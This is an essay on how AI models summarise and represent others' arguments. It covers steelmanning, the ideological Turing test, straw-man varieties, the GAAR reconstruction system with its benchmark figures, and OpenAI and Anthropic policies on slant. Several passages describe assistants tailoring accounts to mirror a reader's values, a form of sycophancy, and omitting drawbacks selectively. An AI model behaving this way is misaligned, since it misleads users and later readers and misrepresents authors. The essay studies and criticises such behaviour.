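Dennett recommends the rules partly because they make an opponent more willing to listen to the criticism. That is a good reason for the shopkeeper to follow all four in a letter to the columnist. An assistant that is only reporting the column needs just the first, and even that rule doesn't exclude a flattering account, since the columnist might be grateful for one.

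A steelman is the strongest possible version of an argument, whether or not anyone has made it. In Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning*, evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint distinguishes this from charity, which means resolving an ambiguity in the speaker's favour. Someone who steelmans an argument changes it even when its meaning is clear. For example, it is charitable to read "shorter" as "quicker", but adding evidence from another city that shops recovered is steelmanning.

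The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011). He named it after Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet against him. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, liberal readers would question all six for an hour, and the readers would then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan thought that being able to state a view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters was a sign of objectivity. (Anthropic has since adopted the test as an aim for Claude.)

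The ideological Turing test partly measures how well someone imitates the other side's style. Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, tried to write as a liberal, and more of his readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to readers who already knew his politics and partly to his using too little aggressive rhetoric. Caplan admitted in Econlib's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test* that he would fail on questions that require knowing a subculture's current vocabulary. A language model, by contrast, imitates vocabulary so well that it might pass while getting the reasons wrong.

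The test has another problem when the assistant has to explain a particular text. Passing it shows that someone can speak for the holders of a view. Most supporters of a charge would readily promise cleaner air, but the columnist hesitates to. A statement that any supporter would accept as their own could therefore misreport the column.

| Standard | What the assistant would do with the column | Who can say whether it succeeded |
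|---|---|---|
| Charity | Read "shorter" journeys as quicker ones | Any careful reader of the column |
| Rapoport's first rule | Restate the case so well that the columnist is grateful | The columnist |
| Ideological Turing test | State the case for a charge as a supporter would | Supporters of the charge |
| Steelman | Add a reason why the benefits outweigh the lost trade | Whoever builds or reads it |

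### Straw men, including accurate ones

All four standards are meant to prevent the straw man, a misstated argument that is easier to attack than the original. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey think this definition is too narrow, and in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) they describe three kinds of straw man.

The textbook straw man distorts what someone said. In one example, a philosopher wants to change how their professional association runs job interviews, and another replies that it would be wrong to abandon the system completely. Someone who says that the columnist wants to ban cars from the city centre distorts the columnist's view in the same way.

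In a weak man, a critic accurately reports the weakest of someone's arguments and refutes it as though it were the only one. Aikin and Casey imagine a supporter of local food who says that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and keeps local farms in business. A critic shows that the savings in transport fuel are tiny and declares the whole movement "loco". The critic may be right about fuel but hasn't answered the points about fertiliser and local farms.

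A hollow man is an argument that nobody in particular has made. It usually begins with "some people", as in "some people want to punish anyone who owns a car".

The weak man is the hardest of these to catch in an assistant's answer, because checking the answer against the source's words finds nothing wrong. "The columnist hopes for cleaner air but admits that this is uncertain" is a faithful sentence, but if it is all the shopkeeper hears of the case for the charge, the columnist seems to have one bad reason instead of three. The risk grows when a user asks what "supporters of the charge" believe, because the assistant can then choose among thousands of supporters, some of whom have made poor arguments.

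Aikin and Casey object to only some weak man arguments. They see no harm in laughing at a blogger who argued that gay marriage would lead to marriage with his box turtle, provided nobody concludes that the other arguments against gay marriage are just as bad. They consider such tactics fallacious when they are used to end a discussion too early or to make an opponent look unworthy of a reply. This may be the right standard for debaters, who can answer back, but it is too lenient for an assistant reporting an argument. A reader who hasn't seen the column gets a false idea of it even if the assistant didn't mean to end the discussion.

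They also describe the reverse mistake, which they call the iron man. The Westboro Baptist Church pickets soldiers' funerals, claiming on its signs that the deaths are God's punishment for tolerating homosexuality. In an imagined conversation, someone defends the church by replacing this with a much more respectable claim, asking whether the church isn't "really suggesting" that a nation's fate depends on its moral character.

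Strengthening one person's argument can also turn their critic's argument into a straw man. When the television interviewer Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor about tax increases under Ronald Reagan, Cantor denied that there had been any. A blogger defended him by arguing that taxes had fallen overall during Reagan's presidency. This was easier to defend than what Cantor had said, but it made Stahl look careless even though her facts were correct. An assistant could do the same to a fact-checker by making a politician's false claim more defensible before explaining it.

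In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) treat the iron man, a strengthened version of an opponent's argument, as showing where open-mindedness stops being a virtue. They object partly because some arguments aren't worth the time it takes to repair them. Time matters less to an assistant, which can repair an argument in seconds, but the repair still damages other people's arguments.

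### The dispute over steelmanning

Much of the argument about steelmanning has taken place on LessWrong and related online forums. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that steelmanning is occasionally useful, but that people who disagree should mostly try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests. Bensinger uses "passing" to mean describing the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, though not necessarily in their jargon. The best reason for this view is that what a person believes is a question of fact, and giving a better argument than theirs answers that question incorrectly. It also hides their mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder for anyone to learn from.

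Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments had been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky found that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thought that a steelman is usually weaker than the original because the person building it hasn't understood the argument they are replacing. Clint similarly argues that steelmanning assumes the builder can already rank the arguments for a position, when an argument may look weak only until one tries to refute it. An assistant might replace the columnist's point about buses with a grander one about public health and lose the one reason that would have interested a shopkeeper whose customers come by bus.

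Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, argues instead that strengthening an argument is usually more useful than learning to state it as its believers would, because other people's beliefs matter to us mainly as a guide to the world. Davis couldn't speak convincingly for believers in extrasensory perception and doesn't think learning to would be worth the time. But when someone makes a flawed criticism of Davis's own ideas, repairing it may expose a real weakness, whereas refuting it as it stands teaches Davis nothing. Programmers likewise correct a colleague's suggestion before accepting it, and nobody feels misrepresented.

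Davis concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning an argument make it worse, and that they should try the ideological Turing test first. But Davis sees trying the test first as a remedy for conversations that have gone wrong.

The philosopher Nahmias (2011) offers another reason to present an opponent's argument as strongly as possible. Nobody can then complain of a straw man, and anyone who defeats the strongest version has presumably defeated the weaker ones too. This reasoning works if the stronger version is the same argument with better support, but not if it rests on different premises. Suppose the assistant gives the shopkeeper a steelman about faster deliveries, and the shopkeeper shows that deliveries wouldn't be any faster. The shopkeeper still hasn't answered the columnist's point about money for buses.

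*In favor of steelmanning* (Addison, 2023) defends the practice as a way to learn. Addison imagines feeling sad and not liking dogs much, and hearing from a friend that a dog would help. The friend talks about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to Addison, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty, which gives Addison the idea of getting a cat. Restating the friend's case perfectly would have been less useful than following up the one part that appealed.

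Addison's account of steelmanning is a good description of how people get ideas from one another, and Addison is frank that the result may differ from the original argument. Addison says that "strongest" means strongest to the person doing the steelmanning, who should worry less about fidelity and treat the result as fan fiction of the other person's idea. A steelman of this kind is therefore a poor way to find out what the other person argued.

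One of Davis's commenters suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the ideological Turing test for people. This distinction settles most of the dispute for an assistant. When a user asks "What does the columnist say?", the question is about a person's text, so the assistant should report the columnist's argument, including its gap. A user who asks "Should the city charge cars?" is asking about a position and needs the best arguments on both sides, whoever made them.

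Assistants also differ from the people in these examples because the author is rarely present. Davis's programmers can reject each other's corrections, and Addison advises that if the other person dislikes your steelman, you may have more to learn from them. But the columnist can't see the assistant's answer and the shopkeeper hasn't read the column, so neither is in a position to object.

Another commenter on Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman an idea they didn't understand. Addison's cat suggests that one fragment can be enough. But an assistant that offers "a stronger case than the columnist's" is comparing two arguments, so it has to get the columnist's right.

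### A steelman made to suit the reader

Which version of an argument is strongest may depend on whose point of view is used to judge it. In *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation*, Stevens (2025) distinguishes three kinds of charity. Egocentric charity means interpreting an argument so that it is strong from the interpreter's point of view. Emic charity means making it strong from the arguer's, and complex charity means doing both. Stevens argues that only complex charity avoids becoming "toxic".

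An assistant brings in another person, since it interprets the column on behalf of a reader. It can therefore build a version that is strong by the reader's lights, whatever the columnist would think of it. The shopkeeper already believes that trade in the centre matters, that delays cost money and that more customers are better than fewer. A steelman built on those premises might go like this:

> The best argument for the charge is that it would help business. Delivery vans lose hours in traffic, and shops pay for those hours. A full bus brings in far more customers than a car and doesn't need a parking space. Some shops may lose trade in the first year, but clearer roads and better buses would make the centre a better place to run a shop.

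The shopkeeper may find this version more persuasive than anything in the column, but hardly any of it is the columnist's argument. The money for buses has become a way to bring in customers, and shorter journeys now matter because of delivery vans. This version also omits the transport office's forecast, the possible benefit to air quality and the exemption for disabled drivers, and it adds a prediction that shops would do better in the long run.

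A parent worried about asthma could make the same request and get a stronger version of the argument based on children's lungs, even though the columnist was unsure about air quality. The two readers would then get the same conclusion with almost entirely different reasons for it.

It is fine to argue from premises that the audience accepts. A shopkeeper who wants to know whether someone in their position has any reason to support the charge should get an answer much like the one above. But as an account of the column, that answer leaves out that some people would accept a loss of trade for quicker journeys or cleaner air. People often ask for an opposing argument to find out what trade-offs others would accept.

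This kind of tailoring would also be hard to detect, because a test that only checks whether a model agrees with its user would count an argument against the user's conclusion as independent. The tailored argument is still a form of perspective sycophancy, since it mirrors the user's values throughout.

An assistant using complex charity would look for a reason that both the columnist and the shopkeeper find strong. There is one here, since the columnist wants money for buses and the shopkeeper may welcome the customers the buses bring, but often there won't be. If an argument rests on a religious premise and the reader is an atheist, any version the reader finds strong probably leaves out the premise. The assistant should then report the premise and explain why it matters to the people who hold it.

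### Saying whose argument it is

An assistant can often give the user both the original argument and a stronger one, as long as it says which is which. "The columnist argues" should introduce only what is in the column, and "a stronger case would be" should introduce the rest. An answer to the shopkeeper could run:

> The columnist argues that the city should charge cars to enter the centre, with disabled drivers exempt. Journeys would be shorter, buses would get more money and the air might be cleaner. The transport office forecasts 15% less traffic. The columnist accepts that some shops may lose trade in the first year but doesn't say why the benefits are worth it. A stronger case, which isn't in the column, would show that trade recovered in cities with a similar charge.

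The remark about what the columnist doesn't say is an evaluation. The last sentence begins a steelman by describing evidence that would strengthen the columnist's argument, without claiming that such evidence exists. The shopkeeper can ignore both and still know what the columnist wrote.

Addison likewise advises people to say that a steelman is their own spin. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky allows steelmanning in conversation if the speaker begins with something like "on my assumptions". An assistant can go further and name the assumption. It could tell the shopkeeper, "If trade matters most to you, the best argument for the charge is probably about deliveries", so that they know the case was built for them.

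Some common phrases make it unclear whether an argument is being reported or strengthened. "What the columnist is really saying" nearly always introduces something the columnist didn't say, as it did in the defence of the Westboro church. "The best version of the columnist's argument" could mean the same argument in better words or a different argument. Teachers use such phrases deliberately. In another of Aikin and Casey's examples, a student makes a muddled objection to the philosopher John Rawls, and the professor replies "you're suggesting that" and gives a much better one. The student learns how to improve the objection, but someone who heard only the professor's version would think the student had made it.

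A single label at the top of a long answer is easy to lose, especially if the user copies one paragraph into a letter to the council. Attributing the added material in the sentence that contains it is safer, but readers may still forget later which parts came from the columnist.

### Reconstructing an argument exactly

Philosophers have a more exact way to report an argument, called argument reconstruction. They list the premises, both stated and unstated, and the conclusion, so that a reader can see how the premises lead to the conclusion. This method can also tempt the writer to steelman, because a writer who supplies an unstated premise can choose one that makes the argument work, even if the original author would have rejected it.

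In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) present a system called Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction (GAAR). Its predecessor, AAR, was designed for comments in reviews of AI papers, where most arguments are deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Everyday arguments are often inductive, going from particular cases to a general claim without guaranteeing it. AAR recast 80.6% of inductive arguments as deductive. Given "Traffic fell in four cities that charged cars, so charges reduce traffic," it might add the premise that whatever happens in four cities happens everywhere, which the author never claimed.

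GAAR works in six stages:

1. A language model looks for fallacies. It does this first because an argument with a formal fallacy, an error in its logical structure, shouldn't come out valid.
2. The model drafts the premises and conclusion, with a guide to four types of argument: deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. (Another version of GAAR uses a list of 60 types.)
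3. The model translates the draft into logical formulas.
4. A logic solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again. If it does, the solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses. Arguments with formal fallacies skip this stage.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A model judge checks the result for accuracy, completeness and parsimony, which means that it misstates nothing, omits no essential premise and includes no unnecessary one. If it fails, the judge's comments go back to stage 2.

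The solver's check in stage 4 is simple to state. It takes the premises P₁ to Pₙ, adds the denial of the conclusion C, and looks for a way to make everything true at once:

P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ∧ ¬C

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For an inductive argument to pass this test, GAAR adds a premise of the form "if this evidence is true, then the generalisation is true". This makes the argument formally valid and puts its doubtful step in a separate premise that a reader can reject.

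A published example shows why the judge matters. The original argument is that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and that we should therefore allow abortion. GAAR's first draft included a general rule covering any two practices that prevent such development. The judge rejected it because the rule would also apply to celibacy, which the author plainly didn't have in mind. The judge accepted the second draft, whose connecting premises mentioned only contraception and abortion.

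GAAR can also preserve an argument's flaws. In another example, the argument is that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about morality, that they do disagree, and that there are therefore no absolutes. This doesn't follow, because cultures might disagree even if absolutes existed, but the reconstruction keeps the invalid step. In an argument against compulsory vaccination, a model had inserted an appeal to Anthony Fauci's authority. The reconstruction keeps that too, saying that "if Dr. Fauci states" a certain claim, compulsory vaccination should be rejected.

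The judge in stage 6 does have instructions to be charitable by preferring the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage. But when Ryu and colleagues later compared GAAR with other methods, they told the judge not to reward a reconstruction for repairing the author's logic. Together the two instructions come close to Clint's distinction between charity and steelmanning.

### The column with its gap left in

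Here is one way to reconstruct the column by hand in GAAR's style:

1. The transport office forecasts that traffic will fall by 15% if the city charges cars to enter the centre. (Stated)
2. If the office forecasts this, journeys would be shorter. (Unstated)
3. So journeys would be shorter. (Stated, and follows from 1 and 2)
4. The charge would raise money for buses. (Stated)
5. The air might be cleaner. (Stated)
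6. Some shops may lose trade in the first year. (Stated)
7. If journeys would be shorter, buses would get money, the air might be cleaner and some shops may lose trade in the first year, then the city should charge cars, except those of disabled drivers. (Unstated)
8. So the city should charge cars to enter the centre, except those of disabled drivers. (Stated, and follows from 3 to 7)

The argument is valid, and it clearly depends most on line 7. Nothing in the column explains why three benefits, one of them doubtful, justify the possible loss of trade, or why disabled drivers should be exempt. Line 2 is also weak because official forecasts can be wrong.

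A steelman would replace line 7 with a better premise, such as "The loss of trade is small and temporary compared with the benefits." The columnist may believe that, but the column doesn't say so. Making line 7 too broad would also be unfaithful. For example, "A city should do anything that shortens journeys and raises money for buses" would commit the columnist to charging cars in every suburb.

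The concession about shops is easy to lose. If a model drafted line 7 without mentioning shops, the proof would no longer need line 6, and the solver would delete it. The completeness check might not restore it, because that check looks for premises that support the conclusion, and a concession doesn't. The argument for the charge would then be valid but mention no drawbacks, much like the account the supporter got. Something similar happened in the argument about abortion, where the solver removed the author's point that the comparison with the morning-after pill was "even closer" because the proof didn't use it.

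An assistant that uses reconstruction to explain a text therefore needs to treat concessions as part of the argument and keep each premise labeled "stated" or "unstated". In the published walkthrough, GAAR's drafts mark the implicit premises, but the finished version doesn't. GPT-5.2 counted about 41% of the premises as implicit in the dataset that Ryu and colleagues built with GAAR. Without the labels, a reader could easily attribute all of these unstated premises to the author.

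### How faithful are the reconstructions?

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with its predecessor and with models simply prompted to reconstruct the argument. A judge chose the more faithful of two reconstructions. The last column shows how often each method beat GAAR, excluding ties.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Faithfulness comparisons won against GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
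| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended thinking | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |

GAAR's reconstructions were all valid, but its design largely guarantees that. They were clearly more faithful than AAR's and about as faithful as GPT-5.2's. GAAR ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, so its six stages may have helped a cheaper model catch up with a more expensive one. Stronger models have since appeared, and the stages may help them less.

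The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5. A human expert checked 120 of its decisions and found 89.2% correct. That accuracy is enough to trust the large gap between GAAR and AAR, but not to separate GAAR from GPT-5.2. Two other judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also preferred GAAR to GPT-5.2. But an invalid reconstruction automatically lost to a valid one in their scores, so the scores don't show whether GAAR's or GPT-5.2's reconstructions were more faithful.

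The researchers then used GAAR to reconstruct 3,175 arguments for a dataset called Arguinas. The arguments came from debate handbooks, a *New York Times* debate column and other collections, and models had written more than half of them. Small models trained on these reconstructions improved at other tasks that involve reasoning about arguments. Qwen3-4B scored higher on all seven such tasks when it learned to reconstruct arguments before training on each task than when it trained on the task alone. Five of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was in judging legal arguments, from 47.2 to 58.5, though that test had only 98 questions. Its accuracy at choosing an argument's unstated assumption rose from 86.5% to 90.8%.

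The results were more mixed for models that had already learned to follow instructions and got no further training on the tasks. One improved on five tasks, but its score on legal arguments fell from 65.4 to 61.8.

Training a model to reason better about arguments didn't make its reports of them more faithful. After training on Arguinas, Qwen3-8B produced valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary version without its thinking mode. Yet the judge found the ordinary version more faithful in 64.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. One possible reason is that the trained model had little practice in reporting a bad argument as bad. Ryu and colleagues left fallacious arguments out of the training because including them lowered scores on the other tasks. They suggest rewarding a model directly for the quality of its reconstructions, but say that this would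 require a sufficiently reliable judge.

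## What do AI developers ask of their assistants, and what if the user wants a slanted account?

Some users ask for a slanted account. A campaigner against the charge on cars may want the column summarised for a newsletter, and a shopkeeper may want to hear only what is wrong with it. The assistant's response depends partly on its developer's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs at length, and both give detailed guidance on honesty and political balance but much less on what an account of someone else's text must preserve.

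### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Faithfulness" here means doing what the user intends, which is separate from fidelity to a source and can conflict with it.

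In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to take an objective point of view unless instructed otherwise. On contested questions, they were to describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide attention according to how well supported and widely accepted each view is. OpenAI has since adjusted some defaults, so individual rules may have changed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Balancing views this way works for "Should the city charge cars?" but not for "What does this column say?" The column argues for one side, and an assistant that gave the other side equal space would make the columnist sound undecided.

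The rule against lying is more useful. OpenAI counts it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The account written for the supporter left out every drawback and gave a false idea of the column, so it seems to break this rule. But the rule covers only deliberate omissions, and a model can slant an account unintentionally.

OpenAI's rule on sycophancy also fails to cover the accounts given to the supporter and the shopkeeper. Under that rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model shouldn't change its stance just to agree. Those accounts took no stance, and all their facts were correct. A separate rule forbids steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", but it applies when the model is pursuing its own agenda, and a model that slants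 an account to match the reader is pursuing the reader's.

OpenAI comes closest to requiring fidelity in its advice on transforming text, for example by translating or reformatting it. The model should change only what the user asked it to change. In one example, a user asks the model to label the data types in code that contains a bug. The model should leave the bug alone and, in a chat, also point it out. The same approach suits a source with a factual mistake, such as the 1903 editorial. But a summary has to change the text, and this rule doesn't help decide which parts it must keep.

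### Who can switch the rules off

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Here "developers" means companies that build products on OpenAI's models.

| Rule, October 2025 version | Who can override it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Respect creators' intellectual property | Nobody | |
| Take an objective point of view | Users and developers | An explicit instruction |
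| Do not lie | Users and developers | An explicit instruction |
| Do not be sycophantic | Users and developers | An explicit instruction |
| Change only what the user asked to change | Users and developers | An explicit instruction |
| Default tone and style | Users and developers | A hint is enough |

Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI can also override the rules in the middle of the table through its own instructions to the model, but it promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use such instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT.

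The difference between an explicit instruction and a hint matters most when the assistant has a profile of the user. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A shopkeeper who asks for a summary hasn't asked for a slanted one, however much the assistant knows about the shop. The October 2026 version covers memory in more detail. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that a model shouldn't use what it knows about a user merely because the information is available, and that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

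If OpenAI's models followed these rules, stored profiles wouldn't cause the kind of drift that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Users can also ask outright for a slanted account. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a frustrated user refuses to hear any more about both sides, and the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. The user has consented to the slant, and a user who knows about it can take it into account when reading the answers.

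But suppose the same user then pastes in the column and asks what it says. Taken literally, the earlier instruction covers the summary too. But the user was probably tired of hearing objections and still wanted an accurate idea of what an opponent had written. The assistant could summarize the column straightforwardly in two sentences and then return to the user's perspective.

### Anthropic's constitution and its list of political behaviours

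Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. That describes the supporter's account almost exactly. But persuasive writing that a user requests doesn't count as lying, because Claude isn't sincerely asserting what it writes.

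For politics, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adds a list of ideal behaviours. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no consensus. If asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints and describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. The last of these is the ideological Turing test again, which protects a charge's supporters as a group more than it protects the columnist.

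Anthropic also trains Claude on first-person statements about its character. In one, Claude says it won't generate rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda", which, taken literally, rules out a campaign newsletter. This conflicts with the list, which allows Claude to argue for most viewpoints. In its own test of political bias, Anthropic also asks models for persuasive essays and treats refusals as a possible sign of bias. Anthropic calls the training on these statements experimental and regularly revises them, so it is hard to predict how Claude would resolve the conflict.

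A July 2025 US executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Anthropic had been training Claude on statements of such rules since early 2024, so they can't have originated with the order.

The list of ideal behaviours applies to Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI gives developers similar freedom. In one of its examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A traders' association could therefore build a news app that describes every column supporting the charge unfavourably. A user who had read OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules might trust the app more than it deserved.

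The same comparison is harder to make for Google, xAI and Meta. When Anthropic tested rival models in November 2025, it ran xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, but ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A system prompt can show what a developer told a model to do, but it is a poor substitute for a document that gives reasons and explains which instruction takes priority when two conflict.

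### Three requests about one column

The two companies' rules lead to similar answers for two of these requests and may diverge on the newsletter.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this column" | An objective account, whatever the user's opinions | An accurate account in neutral terms, with no unsolicited opinion |
| "Summarise it for my campaign newsletter, which opposes the charge" | A partisan text, but no false statements unless the user explicitly asks for them | A partisan text under the list of ideal behaviours, though the statement about propaganda counts against it |
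| "Tell me why this column is wrong" | Arguments against the column | Arguments against the column |

The main problem for the plain summary is that the rules don't specify which details it must keep. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, but no summary can be fully comprehensive, so an assistant could follow all this guidance in good faith and still omit the exemption for disabled drivers.

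The newsletter request could mean a report of the column for the campaign's members or an article attacking it. Either way, the campaigner has openly chosen a side, and OpenAI generally lets its models write from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Its examples include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys and even one for Stalin as a good leader, which opens with a reminder of the millions who died. An honest newsletter item might read:

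> A columnist wants drivers to pay to enter our city centre, with an exemption for disabled people, and promises quicker journeys and money for buses, citing an official forecast of 15% less traffic. But even the columnist admits that some shops may lose trade in the first year, and isn't sure the air would be cleaner. Our shops shouldn't have to take that risk.

Nobody would mistake this for a neutral summary. "Even the columnist admits" makes the concession sound like a confession, and the last sentence is pure campaigning. But everything it attributes to the columnist is in the column. Compare this version:

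> A columnist who supports the charge admits that it will drive customers away from our shops and do nothing for the air.

This version is false because it turns a possible, temporary loss for some shops into a certain loss for all of them, and a doubt into a denial. It would be just as false in a newsletter that supported the charge. It is also bad campaigning, since the columnist could refute it by quoting the column.

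Leaving things out is more acceptable in a campaign newsletter than in a summary because, in Grice's explanation, whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader expects. Its readers don't expect a campaign newsletter to set out the other side's best arguments, so they are less likely to conclude that there are none. But if the item's headline is "What the column says", they have reason to expect a fair report.

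A user who asks "Tell me why this column is wrong" assumes that it is. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. The assistant can't simply confirm that the column is wrong, because whether the city should charge cars depends partly on what people value. But it can give the best objections. The columnist never explains why the benefits are worth the lost trade, and relies on a single forecast for the column's only figure. The assistant shouldn't criticize the columnist for a promise of cleaner air that isn't in the column.

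It could also mention that the case for quicker journeys holds up fairly well if the forecast is right. The October 2025 Spec told models to assume that users want to learn and find out the truth, and to note briefly when a request seems to work against such long-term goals. One sentence is enough, because a shopkeeper who asked for objections shouldn't get a lecture on the merits of the charge.

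### The columnist and the people who read the account later

The columnist isn't part of the conversation and probably never learns about it. OpenAI requires its models to respect creators and their intellectual property, and nobody can override that rule. But the examples it gives for the rule are about copying song lyrics and bypassing paywalls. Authors are therefore more firmly protected against an assistant reproducing their work than misrepresenting it.

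The October 2025 version lists spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person among its risks, but describes it as a mistake by the model. It doesn't discuss a user who wants a living author misquoted.

Instructions in text that a user pastes in also carry no authority over the model. This is a sensible defence against web pages with hidden commands, but it also means the model wouldn't have to obey if the columnist had added "Please don't quote the 15% without saying that it is a forecast". A good assistant would still treat the note as evidence of what the columnist considers essential.

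People who read the account later are in a slightly better position, because OpenAI's rule against misleading people explicitly includes third parties. However, users can override that rule with an explicit instruction, so the campaigner can waive a protection meant for the newsletter's subscribers, who have no say. OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies, but those policies mostly govern what people do with a text after the model has written it.

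Anthropic's constitution is stricter on this point. Anthropic wants Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, including not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for.

OpenAI's 2026 revision may do more for later readers. Newsroom America describes its new value of care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and adherence to relevant professional norms. Accurate attribution is a basic norm of journalism, so a model could reasonably apply this value to a newsletter. Cornelißen also describes a new principle that information suited to a private answer may not belong in a document for other people. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it mustn't reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

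That principle concerns privacy, but slant causes a similar problem. Suppose the shopkeeper asks for only the drawbacks in the column, gets an accurate list and forwards it to the council. The shopkeeper knew what the list left out, but the councillors may take it for a summary of the whole column. The assistant can't prevent this, but it can begin the list with "These are the drawbacks the columnist mentions" so that later readers can see what it covers.

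### Is the user's choice enough?

OpenAI's general principles come close to saying that the user may choose a slanted account. They describe the assistant as a tool that should empower users and maximise their freedom as far as is safe and feasible. In a passage of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can raise something the user may have overlooked, but the user still decides.

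There are also good practical reasons for this view. An assistant rarely knows what a text is for, so a teacher might want a misleading summary for pupils to correct, or a campaigner might want to see how opponents could twist the column before they do. Refusing wouldn't protect the columnist much, since anyone can write one unfair sentence without help.

These arguments are strongest when the choice affects only the person making it. A supporter who asks for just the points in favour has knowingly given up a balanced account, but the columnist and the newsletter's subscribers have not. The teacher's pupils are different because they know the summary is wrong. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article, on the grounds that nobody expects them to be true.

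The statement about propaganda in Claude's training gives weight to other people's interests, but it is too broad. It would rule out the honest newsletter item as well as the dishonest one, even though the honest one doesn't wrong the columnist. Campaigning is an ordinary part of politics, and people who write badly have an equal right to do it.

A better line separates what the campaign says for itself from what it says the columnist wrote. The user should choose the side, the tone and which points to attack, but sentences that report the column should stay accurate whenever a later reader could rely on them. If the campaigner insists on "will drive customers away", the assistant should decline to attribute it to the columnist and offer "We believe the charge will drive customers away" instead. This is stricter than OpenAI's published rule, which allows an explicit instruction to override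 honesty, but it restricts the campaigner very little.

It doesn't settle every case. The campaigner might ask for an item headed "What the column says" that lists only the lost trade and the doubt about the air, both accurately reported. The assistant could write that list but change the heading to "What the column admits".

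## How can fidelity to the source and dependence on the reader be measured?

A rule against slanted accounts is of little use unless someone can tell when an assistant breaks it. Checking this requires comparing an account with its source and with accounts of the same source written for other readers. Researchers have worked mostly on the first comparison, and usually on only half of it.

### Checking each statement

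The usual way to measure fidelity has three steps:

1. Split the account into statements that each say one thing.
2. Look in the source for support for each statement.
3. Divide the number of supported statements by the total.

An account with nine supported statements out of ten scores 90%.

For the browser audit, Xia and colleagues checked whole sentences without splitting them further, which is quicker but coarser. Suppose an account of the column about charging cars contains the sentence "The transport office forecasts 15% less traffic, and shops will soon recover." Only the first half is in the column, so a single pass or fail would misjudge part of the sentence. People miss such mixtures too, and a manual check in *Averaging Bias* found unsupported claims in sentences that human graders had marked as faithful.

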